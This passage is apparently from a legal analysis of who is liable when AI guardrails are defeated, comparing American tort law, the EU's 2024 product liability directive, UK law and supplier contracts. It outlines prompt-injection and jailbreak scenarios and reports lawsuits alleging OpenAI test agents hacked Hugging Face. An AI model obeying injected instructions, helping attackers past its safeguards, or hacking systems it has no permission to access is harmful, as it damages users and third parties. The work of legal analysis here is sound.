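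Federal courts generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an injury when it is offered to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Under that rule, a plaintiff could not use the classifier that Anthropic added in July to prove that Fable 5's earlier guardrail was inadequate. California's state courts, however, admit evidence of later repairs in strict product-liability cases.

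Developers' public warnings are another source of evidence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the companies that warn most honestly about AI create the most evidence that its harms were foreseeable, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They say defence lawyers will reply that the same companies took pains to protect users. One safety report could support both arguments. Its description of a bypass helps the developer if it also records a repair, but helps the patient if it shows that the product launched unchanged.

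A developer that avoids learning about its guardrail's weaknesses still risks liability, because a jury could find that a careful company would have tested for them. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, so companies should document their controls.

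### Was the chatbot a defective product?

A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct, so it can succeed only if the chatbot counts as a product. The *Restatement* on product liability mainly covers tangible goods, and a chatbot's answers are words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The federal appeals court for California held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. The patient's lawyers would therefore direct the claim at the classifiers, access controls and monitoring, not at the answer's words. VandeHei and Allen report that courts are now treating chatbots as products rather than speech.

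Courts in many states then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This test is similar to the balancing in negligence, and the patient could again point to a competitor's guardrail as the alternative. California is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the patient shows that the design caused her injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This burden of proof could decide the case when the probabilities are as uncertain as the invented 4% and 1%.

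California plaintiffs can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is poorly suited to jailbreaks, because ordinary consumers don't know how many hours of expert attack a guardrail should withstand. The patient's status as a bystander is less of a problem, because California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969. Manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a developer that employs people to find jailbreaks would struggle to argue that the attacker's misuse was unforeseeable.

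### Would a better guardrail have saved her?

The patient must prove that she would more likely than not have avoided injury if the developer had taken proper care. In the invented example, the missing classifier would have cut the chance of harm from 4% to 1%, so it would have prevented about three in four harmful attacks. Without more specific evidence, she could argue that it would probably have prevented hers.

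A patient could lose even though the developer was careless, if the classifier it left out was weaker. Suppose the classifier cost $1 million and cut the chance of a successful attack only from 4% to 3%. Leaving it out was careless because it would have saved an expected $2 million. But it would have prevented only one in four of those attacks, so the patient would lose on those figures alone. She could still win if an expert could use the logs to run the attacker's exact prompts through the missing classifier and show that it blocked them.

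The developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. This resembles the "capability gain" axis of Anthropic's severity scale. If a web search would have produced the same attack program, the jailbreak may have made no difference. The argument is weaker if the only alternative was another company's jailbroken chatbot, because then every developer could escape liability by citing the others' chatbots. The patient would answer that this developer supplied the help the attacker used. Courts have not settled how to treat such hypothetical substitutes for a chatbot.

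### Does the attacker's crime break the chain?

The developer's most obvious defence is that a criminal chose to attack the hospital. American lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson applies the idea to a terrorist group that uses a model to recruit members. The model's creator could argue that the group got past the safeguards with elaborate prompts or further training, and that this broke the causal link to the harm.

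Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits this defence. A third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent. For example, a landlord who leaves an apartment building unguarded despite repeated assaults cannot avoid liability by blaming the next assailant, because a guard's purpose would have been to keep assailants out. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable to a tenant on similar facts.

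The rule fits cybersecurity guardrails well, because they exist to stop people from using a model for attacks. The patient would still have to show that the guardrail was unreasonably weak and that this weakness created the kind of risk that injured her. A poor biology classifier would not make the developer liable for an attack on computers. If the attacker spent months developing a technique that no competent tester had anticipated, the developer would have a good defence, mainly because its guardrail was reasonable.

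Even if she wins, the patient may not collect everything from the developer. California juries divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including the criminal. A defendant may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a case about an attack outside a bar, the jury put 75% of the responsibility on the attacker and 20% on the bar. If the patient had $5 million of economic losses and $5 million of damages for suffering (again, invented figures), a developer with a 20% share would owe her $6 million of the $10 million.

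### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts a dangerous recipe, but it probably does not protect the developer of a chatbot that writes the recipe itself, because the statute does not cover content that a company helped to create. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about generative AI when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023.

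The Section 230 defence may be stronger for a system that mostly quotes other people's pages, as a search engine does. Henderson warns that, perversely, the more a developer shapes its model's answers to make them safe, the harder it is to claim they came from someone else. But plaintiffs can often avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about Snap's own product.

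The free-speech defence is harder to assess. Henderson, Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argued in 2023 that the First Amendment probably protects a chatbot's speech-like output, partly because users have a right to receive information. A court that agreed might refuse to allow damages for a general explanation of how hospital networks work, but it would have less reason to protect a working attack program written for one customer.

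Courts have allowed some claims over speech that led to violence. In *Weirum*, California's supreme court rejected the radio station's First Amendment defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed, for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that builds a guardrail intends to prevent criminal use, which also makes an aiding-and-abetting claim difficult for the patient. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social media companies whose services the terrorist group ISIS had used, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. Negligence and design defect are therefore her better claims.

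### The cases so far

In some of the best-known lawsuits, the plaintiffs say the guardrail was missing, and in others the AI system acted without an attacker, so none matches the patient's case exactly.

| Case | What allegedly went wrong | Did anyone attack a guardrail? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app lacked adequate protection for children | No | Settled in January 2026 |
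| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT's protections failed a suicidal teenager | OpenAI says the user got round them | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025; 33 coordinated suits against it in the same court by December 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI did not warn police about a user who became a mass shooter | Disputed | OpenAI asked for dismissal again on 7 December 2026 |
| Suits over Grok's images | Grok made sexualised images of real people | Mostly no, users simply asked | Dispute over the proper court in the best-known case in early 2026 |
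| *LASST v. OpenAI* | OpenAI's agents hacked another company during tests | No | Filed on 29 September 2026 |
| *California v. OpenAI* | The same attack | No | Filed on 16 November 2026 |

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing chatbots made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the product claims continue where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no appeal court reviewed these rulings. They would help the hospital patient, but they do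 not bind other courts because they are one trial judge's preliminary decision. They also offer little guidance on attacks, because the case did not involve anyone defeating a guardrail.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him harmful information, and that OpenAI had rushed the release of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI replied in November that he had misused ChatGPT and broken terms that forbid users from bypassing its protections. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

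Of all the cases, this is the clearest example of a developer defending itself by arguing that the user defeated its guardrail, but the Raines have a strong answer. They allege that ChatGPT suggested how their son could get past its refusals. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations. If the Raines prove their allegation, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the bypass was unforeseeable. The hospital patient would have a stronger case than the Raines in one respect, because a jury could not blame her for the bypass.

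Other families have brought similar claims. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines also sued. One plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and he believes those conversations convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. These suits will probably produce important rulings on duty and design, but a court could decide many of them without discussing a deliberate attack.

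### Strangers hurt by a user

The plaintiffs who most resemble the patient are the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people and injured dozens more on 10 February 2026. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that 37 claims had named OpenAI and Sam Altman by September. British Columbia sued later that month. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province's complaint alleges staff flagged the user's conversations as dangerous, but company leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police. If that is true, the monitoring worked but the leaders did not act on the warning.

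OpenAI first argued that the claims belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). On 7 December it told the federal courts that it had no duty to alert the police. It said it had no special duty like that of psychotherapists, who in California may have to protect an identifiable person whom a patient has threatened (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). This argument is reasonable on the duty to warn, because a company with more than a billion conversations to monitor does not know its users as a therapist knows a patient. But it does not rebut a claim that ChatGPT's own replies made the attack more likely. The hospital patient would rely on such a claim, so she could win even if the courts decided that OpenAI had no duty to warn.

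OpenAI also pointed to over 1,800 refusals in the shooter's conversations and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. The company denied that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier for her to get. The refusals are good evidence that the guardrail often worked, but they are also evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected ample warning signs about this user, which could hurt the company if a court finds that it had a duty to act. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep all of the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so the public may be able to check both sides' descriptions of them.

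The Grok cases also involve people harmed by what someone else asked an AI system to do. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had produced sexualised images of her at users' request, including one based on a photograph of her as a child. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. That argument would not work against a hospital patient who had never accepted the terms. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee brought a proposed class action in California over sexual images that someone had allegedly made from their photographs with xAI's technology. The law firm Lieff Cabraser is pursuing litigation over Grok and another image-generator company, Stability AI.

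The plaintiffs in these cases mainly complain that xAI allowed the images, not that skilled attackers defeated a good filter. Carelessness is therefore easier to prove than in the hospital case, because a plaintiff can ask why the guardrail did not stop a plain request. The crime is also a weak defense for xAI under Section 449, because this kind of abuse is the hazard that a filter on sexual images is meant to prevent.

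### When the AI acts without an attacker

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack do not involve a jailbreak. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law when about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026. The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), says that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from dangerous hacking. It also says that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and that the Hugging Face incident followed within the week. If LASST proves that sequence, it will be a good example of a company failing to fix a known danger.

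The computer-crime law requires that the access be knowing and without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is seeking a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct, not damages. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim for its losses, but it had not sued when LASST filed.

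California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI in November. He alleges that the company tested dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and calls the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This resembles a defence based on industry practice, which *The T.J. Hooper* limits. Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Such government suits may make useful documents public, but an injured person would usually still need their own claim to recover full damages.

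LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. The statute settles only part of that question, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. OpenAI could not use its agents' independence as a defense for the Hugging Face attack, but the developer in the hospital case could still blame the man who jailbroke its chatbot.

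## How does European product liability treat a defeated guardrail?

In the European Union, a person hurt after an attack may not have to prove that the developer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products cause, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that it was disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces.

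The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May, as the original text gave one a day later. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the law can treat an updated product as new if the update makes it more dangerous and changes what it does in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. A chatbot launched in 2024 that only answered questions might well qualify if an update lets it delete files.

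A developer can therefore owe compensation even if it tested thoroughly and fixed flaws quickly. But the victim must still prove that the product was defective. Attackers can get past every guardrail, so most claims after an attack will depend on whether that alone makes a guardrail defective.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings can claim for their losses. In the example of the jailbroken chatbot and the hospital, the patient could sue over her brain damage, but the hospital could not sue over its repair bills.

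| Loss after an attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Only if the owner does not use the data for work at all |
| Stolen or leaked data | No, though data-protection law may help |
| Money lost without any injury or damage | No |
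| A company's own losses | No |

A freelance designer could claim for a ruined laptop she used for both work and private letters, but not for an address book listing both friends and clients. The prompt injections that researchers demonstrated against Slack's assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked information without destroying it, so victims would have to rely on other laws.

The developer cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes, and member states cannot cap the amount. Victims have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

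Developers could argue that a chatbot supplies only information, which is a promising way to keep jailbreaks outside the directive altogether. Under the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The victim would reply that the defect was in the software that should have blocked the answer, much as American plaintiffs direct their claims at a chatbot's design. The developer's argument is much weaker when an agent deletes files, because the recitals describe software as "capable of causing damage through its execution".

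### What safety can the public expect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the victim believed. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which other products it connects to, and whether it can learn after its release. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recitals' examples are a machine operator's lapse in concentration and the way children behave.

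A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. So a notice that an assistant "may follow malicious instructions" would not protect its developer. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. A separately sold guardrail fits that description better than a chatbot does. But courts weigh that failure alongside other circumstances, so a classifier that missed one unusual attack might still be as safe as the public could expect.

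The recitals describe a product as defective if a vulnerability makes it "less safe" than the public may expect. This wording implies that a product can have a vulnerability without being defective, so a successful attack should not by itself prove a defect. The directive doesn't set a number of hours for which a guardrail must withstand attack, and the public has no settled expectation either. Judges will probably have to ask experts what comparable products can resist, which would make strict liability look rather like negligence.

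A small developer that did its best with a weak classifier could avoid liability for negligence but still have sold a defective product. Competitors' guardrails are useful evidence in Europe too, but a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists or comes later. Strengthening a classifier after an attack therefore does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

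### Evidence and presumptions

If a victim presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents, such as a readable summary of how the guardrail handled the attacker's requests. Courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

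This is a large change for countries where parties traditionally disclose little. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. An internal legal memo about an unfixed jailbreak could therefore become evidence.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The presumption based on safety rules will be less useful against AI systems for now, because the AI Act's robustness duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

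Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. This could matter in the earlier American example, where the patient lost solely because the missing classifier would have stopped only one attack in four. In Europe, if she had proved that the chatbot was defective without the classifier, the developer would probably have to use that figure to rebut the presumption.

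In complicated cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and its own adversarial tests may be its best evidence.

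### The defence for unknown flaws

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can seldom use this defence, because the directive does not allow it for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

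A second defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the developer knew, and includes knowledge that emerges while the developer still controls the product. The developer has a fair argument if a criminal invents a jailbreak and uses it the next day, but the argument probably fails if a researcher published the technique three months earlier. The directive imposes no duty to supply updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous weakness unfixed may have to pay for the damage. It also provides no grace period for retraining a classifier, though a court might consider how quickly the public could expect a repair.

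The defence covers only defects that were impossible to discover, so courts will have to decide whether the defect is one particular jailbreak or the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks. The defence could cover many new attacks under the first definition, but it would be almost useless under the second, because developers openly acknowledge that weakness. A developer that knows about a flaw but can't fix it cannot use the defence and has to argue instead that the public could not expect anything better.

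Member states may also restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic-engineering products.

### Models that anyone can download

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes such a guardrail model is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that puts the model into a paid product is liable for defects caused by the volunteer's mistakes as well as its own.

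It is less clear whether the exemption covers an AI company that publishes a model's weights for free. A free product can still be part of a commercial activity, and supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as one. Januschewsky, who builds software, is not certain but suspects that the business context matters more than the price. If so, a large developer could not rely on the exemption merely because the download was free.

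Such a developer would still have a good defence if a stranger removed the guardrails. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer too. The original developer could argue that its version was safe at release and that it could not update the stranger's copy. The victim might answer that the model was defective from the start because its guardrails were so easy to remove.

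### Article 13 and the attacker

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

The first rule is more generous to victims than California's, which reduces what the developer owes for pain and suffering by the criminal's share of the blame. In Europe the developer owes the victim the full amount and has to try to recover the attacker's share from the attacker. But Article 13 applies only when a defect also contributed to the damage. If the guardrail was as good as the public could expect, it was not defective, and the attacker alone is responsible.

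### A stranger's email deletes a family's photos

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to sort her inbox. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions to permanently delete her private photo archive, and the assistant follows them. She has no backup, and a specialist charges €1,500 to recover the pictures.

The directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of recovering it. If nobody could recover the photos, their sentimental value would be a non-material loss, which she could claim only as far as national law allows. If she had a free backup, she would probably have no financial loss to claim.

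She used the assistant exactly as its developer intended, so the argument would be about its defences. The developer could say that no company has learned to stop every prompt injection, and that the public cannot be entitled to something nobody can build. That is a serious argument about the part of the guardrail that detects attacks, but it doesn't justify a design that let one email cause a permanent deletion. A request for confirmation, or a folder that kept deleted files for 30 days, would have saved the photos even after the injection had succeeded. Her best claim is therefore that the assistant could do too much damage once its guardrail failed.

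She could also argue that deleting photos on a stranger's orders is an obvious malfunction, though a court might decide that the software worked normally and the stranger manipulated it. If she proves a defect, the developer owes her the full €1,500, even if the judge considers the stranger 90% to blame. Her compensation might fall if she had switched off a confirmation step or ignored an update that would have prevented the deletion. If the assistant was not defective, she gets nothing from the developer under the directive.

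### A user jailbreaks a chatbot and hurts himself

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make fireworks at home. It refuses, so he uses a jailbreak from an internet forum, follows the chatbot's instructions and burns his hand. His losses come to €100,000.

The developer would first argue that the user was hurt by information. Even if the court rejects that argument, the user has to show that the guardrail was less safe than the public could expect. Developers certainly foresee jailbreaks, but a foreseeable misuse can still be unreasonable, and an adult who works around a refusal is not much like a machine operator who loses concentration. The public may well expect a guardrail to stop a child who rewords a question, but it probably doesn't expect one to protect a determined adult from himself. The user's claim would be stronger if the same jailbreak had been public for months and the developer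 hadn't fixed it.

If he proves a defect, Article 13 lets the court take his fault into account. The directive sets no formula, so one court might put 80% of the fault on him and award €20,000, while another might award nothing. OpenAI's argument in the Raine case, that the user broke its rules by bypassing its protections, would also be relevant.

The result changes if the fire spreads and burns his neighbour. The man is a third party to her claim, so his fault does not reduce her compensation if the chatbot was defective. She also has a better argument about the safety the public may expect, because she never chose to take the risk.

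### National laws

A directive normally has to become national law before one private party can rely on it against another, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to do this. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress, including Spain, Portugal and Greece.

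Germany has since implemented the directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft, and no government bill had reached its parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

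The directive is meant to make the rules nearly identical across the EU, but some national differences are already visible. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for when proof counts as too difficult, which could help victims of attacks on AI systems. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### The law that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

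The proposal would have helped people and companies whose losses fall outside product liability, if national law already gave them a claim. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit began. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

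The withdrawn proposal could have helped the hospital in the earlier example, a person whose assistant leaked private messages, and a victim suing a careless deployer. It would not have created a right to compensation, but without it these claimants depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof, which makes their cases harder to prove.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court has decided that a company can be directly responsible for what its AI system writes. On 28 May 2026, in LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court granted most of an interim injunction that two publishing companies had sought against Google. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked the publishers to scams and unrelated businesses.

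Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, since only Google could influence the AI system and its algorithms. Users could have checked the links, but that did not excuse the false answer. The judges considered whether Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

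The ruling makes it harder for a developer to argue that a chatbot's answer is somebody else's statement. It bears only indirectly on attacks, because nobody had attacked Google's system. The court applied German rules that protect a company's reputation. It ordered Google to stop making the statements, which those rules allow without proof of fault, and awarded no damages. The publishers could not have used the product liability directive, because they are companies. An attack would weaken part of the court's reasoning. If a stranger planted the false claims on a web page and the AI system repeated them, the claims would have a source, and Google would no longer be the only one influencing the answer.

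### The United Kingdom

The new directive does not bind Great Britain. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive, imposes strict liability for defective goods. The Act can cover software inside a car or a toy, but probably not a chatbot used over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

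Until the law changes, a British victim of an attack on a chatbot would usually have to prove negligence or rely on a contract. The woman who lost her photos might use the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which lets consumers claim when digital content damages their other digital content, but only if reasonable care would have prevented the damage. Northern Ireland still follows some EU rules on goods and, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, also had to implement the new directive by 9 December 2026. Two people in the United Kingdom could therefore suffer the same attack but have different rights against the developer.

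## How is the loss divided among developer, guardrail supplier and deployer?

A company that loses money when a guardrail fails cannot claim under the European product liability directive, and American courts seldom let it sue for negligence over purely financial losses. It usually has to rely on contracts that its suppliers wrote.

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service agent on a model it rents from Anthropic, and buys a filter against prompt injection from another company. The agent can look up orders and send emails. A criminal attaches a document containing hidden instructions to a complaint. The filter lets it through, the model obeys, and the agent emails the records of 3,000 customers to the criminal. The shop spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and notices to customers, loses $300,000 in sales, and faces $300,000 in claims from the customers. Over the previous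 year it had paid Anthropic $60,000 and the filter supplier $1,200. (All these figures are invented.)

### Who could have stopped the attack?

Anthropic could have trained the model to better resist such instructions, or added a classifier to detect them. But Anthropic did not know that the shop never sends customer records to outsiders, so the email may have looked like ordinary work.

The filter supplier specialises in spotting hidden instructions, but it can check only what the shop sends it. For example, Apache APISIX, open-source software that routes requests to AI models, has a plug-in for a commercial filter called Lakera Guard. According to the APISIX documentation, the filter cannot inspect requests that bypass the software's AI proxy, and the software lets those requests through by default. If the criminal's document took such a route, the shop had failed to connect the filter properly.

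Of the three parties, the shop had the most control. It let the agent email anyone and read every customer's record, though the agent needed only the record of the customer it was helping. Restricting either permission would have prevented most of the loss, even after the filter and the model had both failed. That is a good reason for the shop to bear part of the loss, but under the contracts it bears almost all of it.

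### What the shop can recover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the shop gets the model "as is", with no warranty that its answers are accurate or error-free. The shop would therefore struggle to show that a successful injection broke the contract. Even if it could, the terms exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue and lost data, and cap liability for other losses at the previous 12 months' fees. The cap also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability.

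SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* are typical of what a small filter supplier might offer. They cap its liability at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, even if "a prompt injection gets through despite using our service". If the shop had bought this filter, it could recover at most $61,200 from its two suppliers, about 6% of its $1 million loss.

OpenAI's contract for business customers, published in May 2025, is slightly more generous. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, and it cannot exclude indirect losses if it breaks its security commitments. But the cap of 12 months' fees still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Under that cap, a shop that lost $300,000 in sales because OpenAI broke a security commitment could claim for those sales but recover no more than a year's fees. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies'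 terms, reports that the version dated January 2026 keeps the cap and its exceptions (*OpenAI Business Terms* and *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026).

The shop might instead buy its guardrail from a cloud platform such as Amazon's AWS. The AWS (2026) customer agreement caps liability at what the customer paid for the services that gave rise to it. A shop that spent $2,000 of a $200,000 cloud bill on the guardrail might therefore be limited to recovering $2,000.

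| Supplier | What it promises | Most it owes the shop for an injection | Outsiders' claims the shop must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing about accuracy or errors | 12 months' fees | Those related to inputs from the shop or its users, or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies |
| OpenAI | The service will match its documentation | 12 months' fees, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately | Those related to the shop's application or content, or to use that breaks the contract |
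| AWS | Reasonable measures to help secure data, but no warranty that it will be secure | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | Those about the shop's use of the services |
| SafePrompt | Nothing | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Those arising from the shop's use of the service |

The law limits these caps a little. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's supreme court refused to enforce a cap on damages for wilful injury. The ruling would help a shop whose supplier harmed it deliberately, but not one whose supplier was careless. A bank that spends millions may be able to negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, while a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

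### When the shop must pay its suppliers

The shop may also owe its suppliers money, because each contract contains an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from an outsider's claim. If the 3,000 customers sue Anthropic as well as the shop, the shop must defend Anthropic against claims related to inputs from the shop or its users, and the criminal's document was arguably such an input. This duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. The indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 contract covers any claim related to the customer's application, with no exception for OpenAI's own fault.

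The liability caps at Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS do not apply to indemnities. The shop could therefore owe an unlimited amount for legal claims against its supplier, while the supplier normally owes at most a year's fees if the shop's data is stolen. The three companies also indemnify their customers, but for intellectual-property claims, so the indemnity does not help the shop after a prompt injection.

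Those intellectual-property promises could be a useful model for covering losses from attacks. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses protection against copyright claims over the model's output if it disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. AWS has a similar condition for customers who fail to switch on available filters. None of these four suppliers' standard terms offers such conditional cover for prompt injection, but a developer could agree to cover part of the loss if the customer had used the recommended guardrails and required a person to confirm risky actions. The developer would then have a financial stake in how well those guardrails worked.

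### A duty to test and a ban on attacking

Anthropic leaves the shop to judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also makes users responsible for making sure the agents they build follow its rules, including when those agents act through other software. AWS's *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) holds customers and their users responsible for every action or failure to act that results from their use of its AI services. Customers who use those services for consequential decisions, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, must also test them and arrange human oversight.

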